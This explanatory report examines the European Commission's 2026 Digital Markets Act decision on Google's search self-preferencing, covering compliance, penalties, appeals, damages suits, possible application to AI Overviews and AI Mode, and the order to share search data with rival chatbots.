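Railways have published less about their traffic, but they share the airlines' concern. In a joint statement on 23 July 2026, the European railway association CER joined airline and hospitality groups in arguing that a layout favouring intermediaries would shift value away from companies that invest in selling directly and make them more dependent on others. The groups gave no figures. They asked for "fair and non-discriminatory visibility" for direct suppliers and for accurate, transparent prices.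 Google's September layout gives suppliers their own unit but leaves out live prices, so it only partly meets these demands.

### The case of the shops

Shops have the most to lose from changes to advertising. Most of Google's product ads lead straight to a shop, and comparison sites want more of that space. Niccolo Ciulli of EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, told the conference that removing listing ads would raise the price of advertising and hurt small businesses most. He also complained that boxes for intermediaries were pushing ordinary results further down the page.

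One trade association told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid traffic because of Google's DMA changes. This is the largest loss any group has reported, but "some retailers" could be a handful of badly affected shops. The Commission's summary omits how many there were, how large they were, and whether they lost sales. Small shops also compete with large retailers and marketplaces for the same clicks, so changes that help EuroCommerce's larger members may not help small shops.

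### Where suppliers disagree with Google

Direct suppliers agree with Google that the 2024 redesign reduced their visibility and helped intermediaries, and that a further shift in this direction would be harmful. Google has used this agreement to its advantage, warning in its statement about the September redesign of "boosting online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses".

Google and the suppliers disagree about the law and about who is responsible. In 2025 Google asked the Commission to withdraw its open investigations. The railways, airlines and hospitality groups welcomed the decision in the search investigation and blamed Alphabet's solutions for the risk to suppliers. A week after the redesign, HOTREC called for strict enforcement of the DMA. Hotels need the DMA to restrain Booking.com, so they have little interest in weakening it to restore Google's map.

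Thomas Kramler, who heads one of the Commission's digital platforms units, told the conference that a balanced solution for intermediaries' visibility "means trade-offs".

### Traffic since 8 September 2026

No traffic or booking data from Google, intermediaries or suppliers are known for the period after the September redesign. Google's statement to Reuters that the new changes would hurt European businesses was a forecast. HOTREC's survey appeared on 15 September, too early to measure any effect.

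The 2024 figures are a poor guide to how traffic will change, because the new page gives booking sites more prominence but also gives hotels their own free unit. The outcome may depend on how often Google shows the hotels' unit and where on the page it appears.

Hotels could measure the effect by comparing visitors from Vienna with visitors from London, where the old page remains. They would need to include bookings through intermediaries, which Mirai's studies left out, and cover at least a full year, since a hotel in Lisbon has different guests in November than in July.

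## Has Google now complied, and what happens if it has not?

The European Commission has not said whether Google's new results page complies with the July decision. In mid-October 2026, about three weeks after the likely deadline, it was still discussing the changes with Google, and it does not appear to have announced anything since. The redesign seems close to what the Commission wanted for hotels and flights, but it is less likely to be enough for product advertisements, sports and games.

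### The deadline

The Commission gave Alphabet 60 calendar days from notification, the day the company formally received the decision, to end the breach. PPC Land reports that Alphabet also had to explain within that period how it planned to comply. The decision does not give the notification date. If Alphabet was notified on 23 July, the day the decision was adopted, the period ended on 21 September 2026. If it was notified a few days later, the deadline was later by the same number of days.

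Google launched the new layout on 8 September, so it met the deadline for whatever problems the layout fixed. The same is not true of changes that Google was still testing because, as PPC Land puts it, "Testing does not stop the clock." If Google was showing a fairer sports page to only a small share of users on 21 September, the breach continued for everyone else.

### What the Commission has said

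On 8 May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that Google's proposed solution was "simply not strong enough" and that the company would get a little more time, according to Reuters' *Google has bit more time to address concerns in EU investigation* (2026).

By 23 July the European Commission was more positive about some of the proposals. It used the phrase "substantial progress" only for the changes to free results, such as those for shopping, hotels and flights. It was still assessing the changes to shopping advertisements and sports, and did not praise them.

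"Substantial progress" is weaker than compliance, and the Commission was describing proposals and tests, since most users did not yet have the new layout. It could praise Google on the day it fined the company because the decision concerned the page Europeans had been using since March 2024.

The Commission's latest known comments date from 14 October. *EU says it is in talks with Google over changes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which Regnier said, "We are currently in dialogue with Google," and declined to prejudge the outcome. The Commission acknowledged that Google had started changing its search results. It said it would assess the measures carefully and ask other companies and third parties for their views.

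In these remarks, the Commission neither accepted the redesign nor accused Google of missing the deadline.

### How the redesign compares with the order

The order covers all nine services in the decision, but the Commission named only some of them in July. The table lists the Commission's comments alongside what is publicly known about the results page since September.

| Service in the decision | The Commission's comment in July 2026 | The page since September 2026 |
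| --- | --- | --- |
| Lodging, flights, free product listings | Substantial progress | New units for comparison services and suppliers |
| Trains | Not named | The same new units |
| Local places, such as restaurants | Not named | New units planned, launch date unclear |
| Google Maps | Not named | Unclear |
| Paid product advertisements | Under assessment | No known change |
| Sports | Under assessment | Links to outside sites beside Google's own panel |
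| Translation | Not named | Links to outside sites |
| Games | Not named | No known change |

Google's case for compliance is strongest on hotels. Booking sites' lists now have live prices, and Google's own list has lost its calendar and filters, so it would be hard to argue that Google still gives its own hotel comparison better placement.

Booking sites may still object to needing Google's approval and having to send it data. Hotels fear that Google's solutions favour intermediaries, so the two groups will probably ask for opposite changes when the Commission consults the market.

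Google's compliance looks more doubtful for sports results. Google has kept the panel of licensed data that the Commission objected to. A row of links next to it gives sites like Kicker.de or flashscore.es more visibility than before, but not obviously as much as the panel. If the Commission applies its July reasoning strictly, it will probably want Google to do more.

The lack of known changes to advertisements and games is weaker evidence, because Google may have changed them without telling website owners or agreed on a later date with the Commission. But Google must demonstrate compliance, so it cannot wait for someone else to prove that it still shows the solitaire box.

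### What daily penalties could cost

If the Commission concludes that Google did not comply in time, it can impose periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day that a breach continues, but only by adopting a further decision. According to PPC Land, Google is exposed to these payments from the end of the 60 days until it complies. The Commission could therefore take months to decide and still charge Google for those months.

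The maximum is 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, for each day. Using Alphabet's turnover in 2025:

- €356.5 billion ÷ 365 = about €977 million a day
- 5% of €977 million = about €49 million a day

At that rate, penalties would exceed the €460 million fine in less than ten days and would total about €3.7 billion from 22 September to 5 December 2026. This is the maximum, and the Commission could choose a much lower rate. If it decides in 2027, it will have to use Alphabet's 2026 turnover, which would change the maximum.

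The daily penalty is capped at 5% of Google's average daily worldwide turnover, so Google would owe about €17.8 billion only if it paid the maximum every day for a year. Many reports instead give the cap as 5% of annual turnover. The mistake probably comes from the Commission's announcement, which mentioned penalties of "up to 5% of its total worldwide turnover" and left out the words "average daily". PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026) repeated the Commission's wording the same day. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) and Kirkwood gave the rule correctly.

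It is unclear whether the Commission wants to use this power. In July, *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* (Foo, 2026) interpreted the Commission's praise for the "constructive dialogue" as a sign that daily penalties were "likely off the table". This was a reporter's interpretation, published before anyone outside the tests had seen the new page. The October statement is consistent with it, since a regulator about to impose penalties would be less likely to stress dialogue. But the Commission was also careful not to rule anything out.

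Campaigners want tougher enforcement. The Open Markets Institute's *Europe's €890 million Google Fine is 'Bare Minimum'* called the fines "pocket change" for a company with over $400 billion in revenue, and demanded swift action to make Google comply. The group campaigns against corporate concentration, but the figures support its criticism. A one-off fine of €460 million is about half of Alphabet's average daily revenue. Penalties near the cap would be a continuing cost of 5% of revenue, which even Alphabet would have reason to avoid.

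The DMA also has heavier sanctions for repeat offenders. Article 30 doubles the maximum fine to 20% of annual turnover if a gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years. Under Article 18, three non-compliance decisions within eight years count as systematic non-compliance. If the gatekeeper has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission can impose further remedies after a market investigation, including the sale of part of the business.

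Google received two such decisions on 23 July, one for search and one for its app store. A third could come from a separate DMA investigation into how it ranks news in search results. According to Stanciuc, Google has offered changes to settle that case. Some critics already want structural remedies. Max Bank of the campaign group Rebalance Now told Kirkwood that the EU should make Google sell its advertising business. A sale is a distant prospect, and it is not obvious how it would help a booking site get a better place on the results page.

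### Has Google appealed?

Google said on the day of the decision that it was evaluating an appeal (PPC Land, 2026). Five days later, *Google rivals line up seeking damages after record $1 billion EU fine* reported that Google "may yet challenge" the fine (Mukherjee and Foo, 2026). No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal against this decision since then.

Google did appeal in September against other DMA orders, those of 16 July on search data and Android, so confusion is likely. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as objecting to decisions that would make it share search histories and "weaken vital security protections on Android". Google did not mention self-preferencing.

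The deadline for an appeal has probably passed. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company has two months from notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and the court's rules add ten days. If Alphabet received the decision on 23 July, the deadline passed in early October. No appeal has been reported, but Google may have filed one without announcing it, because companies need not publicise a case and the EU's Official Journal lists new cases with some delay.

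Google's record suggests that it will appeal before the deadline. It fought both the 2017 Shopping decision and a 2018 fine over its Android operating system up to the Court of Justice. Xinhua reports that the General Court reduced the Android fine from €4.343 billion to €4.125 billion in 2022, and that the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026. Eight years of litigation saved Google about 5% of that fine. An appeal against the Commission's July decision could achieve more, because it could overturn a new legal test before the Commission applies it to other services.

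Google has not published any grounds of appeal. The most likely grounds are the arguments Alphabet made during the investigation, particularly those about the definition of search results, the meaning of "similar" services and the lack of evidence of harm.

Kent Walker has objected publicly that "we are having to strip away real-time Search features". This objection would help Google less in court, because the Commission's lawyers could reply that Google chose to remove them.

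An appeal would not suspend the fine. PPC Land reports that Alphabet had three months from notification to pay, or until about 23 October, and that interest then accrues at the European Central Bank's main refinancing rate plus 3.5 percentage points. If Alphabet goes to court, it can provide a financial guarantee or make a provisional payment while the case continues.

The order to change the results page would also stay in force. Under Article 278 of the same treaty, a court action does not suspend a decision, but the company can ask the court to suspend it. The company normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Google might find that difficult, because Pape and Rossi detected no significant change in visits to google.com after the 2024 redesign, and Google has already introduced the new layout.

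### Rivals' claims for damages

Google could end up paying far more to its rivals than to the EU. Mukherjee and Foo estimate that companies are seeking up to $10 billion in damages, based on cases in half a dozen countries. Most of the large lawsuits are older than the July fine, although Mukherjee and Foo say the fine set them off. PriceRunner, a Swedish comparison site now owned by the payments company Klarna, sued in 2022.

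Hajdari (2026), in *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine*, explains that nearly all the cases rest on the 2017 Shopping decision. They are "follow-on" claims, in which a company relies on a breach that the Commission has already established and has to prove only what the breach cost it. The main cases are:

| Claimant | Amount sought | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
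| Idealo (Germany) | €3.3 billion | Berlin court awarded €465 million in November 2025 |
| Producto (Germany) | €290 million | Berlin court awarded about €107 million |
| PriceRunner (Sweden) | Several billion | Stockholm court awarded about €1.7 billion, with interest, in July 2026 |
| Moltiply, owner of Trovaprezzi (Italy) | €2.97 billion | Pending |
| Two groups backed by the litigation funder LitFin (Netherlands) | Over $1 billion combined | Pending |

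The German court awarded Idealo about 14% of what it had asked for, so the $10 billion total is a poor guide to what Google will pay. Still, the award to PriceRunner alone is more than three times the July fine for self-preferencing. Klarna's lawyer Pontus Scherp expects an appeal to take more than a year. Google says the lawsuits have no merit and that the companies behind them are "looking for a payout", but it has settled with two British companies, Foundem and Connexity. The terms of the Foundem settlement are confidential.

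The July decision does not change the legal basis of these cases. Hajdari argues that it weakens one of Google's defences, that its 2017 changes fixed the problem and kept any harm brief. Richard Stables, the head of the British comparison site Kelkoo, made the same point to Reuters. He has billions of pounds at stake, but the argument is reasonable. It is limited, though, because the Commission applied a different law in July. Google could have complied with competition law after 2017 and still have broken the stricter DMA from 2024.

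Some companies may also sue over the DMA breach itself. Thomas Höppner, whose law firm advised Idealo, expects "a new wave of litigation" covering both the DMA period and earlier years. This is plausible because the July decision covers more than shopping, and a hotel or flight comparison site could not rely directly on a finding about shopping alone. Article 39 of the DMA would help such a claimant because it bars national courts from contradicting a Commission decision made under the DMA.

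The claimant would then have to prove its losses with little help from the Commission, which did not examine harm. A booking site would need to estimate how many visitors it would have had if Google had treated it equally. The figures published so far are not good enough for that. Mirai's studies measured what hotels lost from Google's first attempt to comply, not what booking sites lost from unequal treatment.

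Damages may also be a weak deterrent because they come so late. LitFin's chief operating officer, Matej Pardo, who profits when such claims succeed, told Reuters that claimants can wait up to eight years and called fines "a cost of doing business".

### Why the decision took so long

Under the DMA, the Commission should aim to reach a non-compliance decision within twelve months of opening a case. It opened this one on 25 March 2024 and took 28 months to reach a decision. In March 2026, eighteen organisations wrote to the Commission demanding a decision. Kirkwood mentions a later open letter from more than 60 organisations calling for better enforcement of the law.

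The Commission's own explanation is that the case was difficult and Google needed time to improve its offer. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, called the cases "complicated". Regnier's remarks in May are direct evidence that the Commission extended the talks because it found Google's proposal too weak.

Many observers suspect that the United States contributed to the delay. The Trump administration regards the DMA as an attack on American companies. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a separate advertising case, President Donald Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which can lead to tariffs. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the DMA accounted for "90% of the problems" in US-EU trade negotiations, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood cites.

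New US tariffs were looming when the Commission announced the fine, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer responded that the fine and other EU actions were "driving massive uncertainty" for American exports. Foo points out that Greer mentioned no plans to retaliate.

The Commission denies that any of this affected its decision. A senior EU official told The Guardian that the timing was unrelated to tariffs and that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate American companies on its territory. Ribera described enforcement as a "duty to defend rule of law", according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026).

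The threats and the delay are well documented, but the link between them is an inference. Kirkwood mentions earlier reports that the Commission delayed the decision because it was worried about Trump's reaction, but considers the cause unclear. No internal document or named official appears to have confirmed those reports.

The Commission opened its cases against Apple and Meta on the same day as the Google investigation and fined both companies in April 2025, about thirteen months later. Trump was already in office and threatening tariffs, so American pressure did not always stop the Commission from acting. But Google waited fifteen months longer for its decision, and the complexity of a search page may not explain all of that delay. A regulator would give Google more time to improve its offer if it wanted a better solution or if it wanted to postpone a quarrel with Washington, so the Commission's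 account and the critics' account can both be true.

There is even less evidence on whether political caution affected the size of the fine. The fine was a small fraction of the legal maximum, which is consistent with the Commission wanting to avoid provoking Trump. But the Commission gave legal reasons for the amount, which falls between the fines for Meta and Apple. Comparing the three fines does not rule out political caution, because the Commission set them all under the same pressure.

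Marco Pescarmona, the chairman of Moltiply, which is suing Google for almost €3 billion, believes the Commission lacks the will to use the DMA fully. He told Reuters that the law is "so effective that they're afraid to use it". The July decision is some evidence against him, but whether the Commission imposes daily penalties would be a better test. The DMA sets no deadline for that decision, so if the Commission were reluctant to confront the United States, it could keep talking to Google.

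## What does the ruling mean for Google's AI answers?

The European Commission's July decision makes no finding on AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, or on AI Mode, a search page where users ask a chatbot questions.

When it announced the fine, the European Commission wrote only that it "takes note" of Google's proposals for applying the decision's principles to the two features, and that talks would continue. Neither side appears to have published the proposals. Hirst (2026), in *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar*, had reported in April that officials confirmed they were discussing AI answers with Google. The Commission was also considering changes to the DMA's rules to cover chatbots. In July it gave no timeline for the talks, PPC Land notes, and it does not appear to have announced any result since.

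### Google's other services inside an AI answer

In LG Berlin II (2026), a trade mark case about imitation perfumes, a Berlin regional court described how the two features work. Google's system finds web pages that match the query, and a language model summarises them, with links to the pages. AI Mode does much the same but also takes follow-up questions. The system writes a new text for every query, so the same question can produce different answers.

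Part of the July order may already apply to these answers, because it bars Google from replacing the old conduct with anything that has an equivalent object or effect. If Google put the calendar, filters and live hotel prices it removed in September inside an AI Overview, the Commission could argue that the unlawful hotel service had simply moved, without having to decide whether the summary around it was also a service.

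Advertisements raise the same issue. The Berlin court noted that some AI Overviews about perfume had a row of "sponsored products" directly above the text. If these were the product ads that the Commission treated as a comparison-shopping service in July, Google would find it hard to avoid that finding just because the ads now appear with an AI answer.

### Is the written answer a separate service?

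Neither the Commission nor an EU court is known to have applied the decision's three-part test to the text of an AI answer, so the following is analysis rather than settled law.

How the Commission's test of functions applies to an AI answer depends largely on the question. Suppose the traveller in Vienna asks AI Mode which hotels near the river in Lisbon have a room under €150 next weekend, and gets three names with prices. The follow-up "only those with free cancellation" then works like a filter. If the traveller can also start a booking from the answer, it does most of what the old hotel unit did. An answer about which districts of Lisbon are quiet at night has none of these functions.

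Google has a good defence for ordinary summaries under the test of sources, because it builds them from pages it has crawled. The defence is weaker if an answer relies mainly on hotel price feeds, product listings or licensed sports data. A rival might also argue, not very convincingly, that a summary is like Google's solitaire game because Google's model generates the text just as its programmers wrote the game. A summary is meant to pass on what other sites have published, whereas the game contains nothing from the web.

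Google can also repeat its argument that search results may take any format. Recital 51, which the European Commission quoted when it opened its investigation in 2024, mentions "groups of results specialised in a certain topic". AI Overviews are not specialised in a certain topic, which helps Google's case. However, the recital also covers services embedded in the results, so the argument is not conclusive.

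Google gained another argument from the Commission's data-sharing order of 16 July 2026. For that order, the Commission had to decide whether AI chatbots count as search engines. According to PPC Land, Alphabet argued that they were virtual assistants, which people use for a different purpose. The Commission disagreed, finding that the search component of a chatbot "does not differ" from that of a traditional search engine, because it also crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks. It also applied this reasoning to Gemini, Google's own chatbot.

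Both sides could find those positions awkward in a case about AI Mode. If a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine, Google can argue that AI Mode is part of Google Search. But it would have to explain why AI Mode has the same purpose as a search engine when, in its view, other chatbots do not. The Commission would have less difficulty, because it accepted that a search engine can be one part "of a broader service". It could agree that AI Mode searches the web and still find that comparing hotels there is a separate service.

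The ban looks difficult to apply to a plain summary of crawled pages, but it would be much easier to apply to an answer that lets people compare offers at live prices.

### The Frankfurt ruling

One national court has considered Article 6(5) and AI Overviews together, and it ruled in Google's favor. On 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an urgent application from a group of doctors who perform penis enlargements. According to an AI Overview on the subject, surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. The doctors said that surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold it in place, and that the error would drive patients away.

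The plaintiffs sued mainly under German competition law. The court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, and that these summaries probably reduce visits to websites. But it found that the rest of the summary explained the operation correctly, so a reader would not be misled.

The doctors also argued that Google was favouring its own service, but PPC Land reports that the court rejected this for two reasons. The summary was a search result under the DMA's definition, because Google generated it from pages in its index in response to a query. It also did not send users to another medical provider that worked with Google and competed with the doctors. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* adds that the court did not decide whether the summary was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

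The ruling is weak support for Google today. It came from a regional court in urgent proceedings, and the judges called the doctors' DMA arguments "disappointingly shallow". It also came ten months before the Commission's decision, whose reasoning undermines both of the court's grounds. The Commission treated the hotel map as both a search result and a service, so calling an AI Overview a search result does not take it outside the ban. The Commission also did not make sending customers to a partner a condition of the ban, since the solitaire game does not send them anywhere.

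The doctors would probably still lose under the Commission's test, because the operations they perform are not a similar service to Google's summary. A medical information site would have had a stronger case.

German authorities have since disagreed about whose content an AI Overview is. On 28 May, a Munich court held that the summaries are Google's own content, "not mere search results" (LG München I, 2026). It ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about the claimant, a publishing company according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Connor, writing for the broadcaster DW, reported that Google would appeal. On 1 June, the Berlin court rejected the perfume company's application, finding that Google only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. Germany's media regulators sided with the Munich view in July, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's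 AI Overviews subject to German media law*.

These cases concern defamation, trade marks and media law, so they do not decide how the DMA applies. A court could hold Google responsible for a false sentence in an AI answer without finding that the answer is a competing service. A rival could still use the Munich view to argue that an AI answer is more than search output.

### Chatbots, comparison sites and publishers

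Even if an AI answer is a separate service, the ban applies only if Google Search also ranks similar services from other companies. Which services are similar depends on the task the answer performs.

Comparison sites have the clearest claim against Google's AI answers. An AI answer that lists hotels by price and date does the same job as Booking.com, which Google already ranks for the same searches.

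Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude look even more similar to AI Mode, and in the data order the Commission described them as competing with Gemini and AI Overviews. Google might argue that it has nothing to rank, because ChatGPT's answer about Lisbon does not exist until somebody asks for it. But the July decision covers translation sites, which also produce their text on request, and this weakens that argument. The bigger difficulty for the chatbots is the Commission's view that they contain search engines. If ChatGPT competes with Google Search itself rather than with a separate service on the results page, the self-preferencing ban gives it little help.

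The publishers whose pages Google uses most may have the weakest case under Article 6(5). A travel magazine's guide to Lisbon may answer the same question as an AI Overview, and the Commission accepted sports sites as similar to Google's sports panel. But the Commission objected to that panel because Google filled it with licensed data. An AI Overview that summarises a guide Google has crawled looks more like ordinary search output.

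Competition law may suit publishers better than the Digital Markets Act. On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened a separate case into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers without paying them fairly or giving them a workable way to refuse. Google has since introduced an opt-out, and the Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use it, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). EU regulators have also warned, in a paper quoted by PPC Land, that building AI into large platforms may affect the "traffic volume and visibility" of content providers.

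### What equal prominence could look like

Google can give a rival a box the same size as its own on a page made up of separate units, but a single written answer has no obvious place for a rival's box.

Google could treat the links in its answers as the remedy, since AI Overviews already link to the sites they draw on. This would require little change, but a traveller who has read three hotel names and prices in the answer has less reason to click. Rivals would also be supplying material for Google's answer while Google kept the most prominent place. The Commission objected to something similar in July, when it ruled that Google could not make rivals become its business partners in return for equal prominence. That objection may not apply here, because crawling a public page is not a partnership.

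Google could also borrow from the September hotel page. For a question about hotels, it could write a short introduction and then open a list from Booking.com or Expedia, under that company's name. For general questions, it could let users choose which company's chatbot answers. That would be a much larger change, and it would make sense only if the Commission decided that AI Mode as a whole was a separate service.

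Google could also keep its answers but remove live prices, comparisons and booking tools from them. This is the simplest way to comply and the closest to what Google did with its own list of hotels, but it would make AI Mode less useful in Europe.

Any of these solutions would be hard to check. Because the system writes a new answer each time, it might recommend Booking.com on Monday and Google's own hotel site on Tuesday. A regulator would have to ask the same questions many times and record how often each service appeared, in what order, and how it was described.

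### Search data for rival chatbots

The order of 16 July deals with a different advantage, Google's record of what people search for, what it shows them and what they click. Google uses this record to improve its results, and the Commission believes it also makes Google's chatbots better than their rivals at finding information on the web. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share such data with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data.

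Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but PPC Land reports that only one company had licensed it, and that company had acquired only a small sample. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule and a second threshold for clicks and rankings together removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, but only 30% to 40% of total search volume.

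The Commission replaced most of these terms. Its Q&A, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, gives the new ones, and PPC Land describes the old offer.

| | Google's earlier offer | The July 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Eligible |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, otherwise as close to Google's own access as feasible |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
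| Price | About €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter | Normally the added cost of sharing, plus a reasonable return |

Google must begin sharing the data in January 2027. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. A chatbot company may use the data to improve how it finds and ranks web pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model, target advertising or systematically copy Google's results.

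From July 2027, a companion order will let Android users wake a rival AI assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, such as by booking a taxi (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

### Is the search data anonymous?

Google's main objection is privacy. In April 2026 it told a Politico newsletter that its security team had defeated the Commission's proposed safeguards in less than two hours. Google said the team had linked searches to named users, including some searches that revealed sensitive details such as a pregnancy.

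That test was of the April draft. The Commission changed the measures after outside testing, and the final version has three main technical steps:

1. Google removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could connect one person's searches.
2. It deletes searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses and passwords.
3. It makes location and other details less precise, or deletes searches, until each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 999 others.

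Google's threshold of 30 counted people who had typed the same words, while the Commission's threshold of 1,000 counts people with the same general characteristics, so the higher number is not necessarily stricter. A search that only one person has ever made could apparently pass the Commission's filters if every word in it were common. Small search engines need such searches most because they rarely see them, but such searches are also the riskiest to release, since a combination of ordinary words can identify someone.

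The Commission relies partly on contracts to cover this remaining risk. Companies must keep the data separate from other datasets, may not pass it on and may not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check them before they receive any data, again within six months and then every year. These rules make misuse less likely, but they do not make it harder to identify people from the data. Whether contracts can count towards anonymisation is therefore an important legal question. The guidelines the Commission followed, which it wrote jointly with the EU's data protection board, were still a draft.

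In June, Google asked for more time, proposing 60 days to develop a method and 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gives it six months to finish such a case, and because it thought that reopening the case later for this purpose would be an abuse of the process. These are legal reasons, and they do not address the argument that more testing would have been useful.

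Google's campaign against the draft makes public opposition to it harder to interpret. Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation, according to PPC Land, and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. The Commission says it assessed every submission on its merits. The number of critical submissions is poor evidence of how large the privacy risk is, although the payments do not reduce that risk.

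### The appeal of September 2026

Google has appealed both July orders to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. On the data order, Schwartz quotes Google's objection to sharing "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". "Search history" is misleading, because the final dataset is meant to break the link between one person's searches. The complaint about weak anonymisation is more serious, for the reasons above. Google also argues that users have not knowingly consented to the sharing and that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

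Google also asked the court to suspend the data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Its argument for suspension is stronger here than it would be for the results page, because nobody can recall search records once they have leaked, whereas Google could restore a hotel map if it won. The Commission can reply that no company will receive data before passing an audit. No ruling on the request appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing the data in January.
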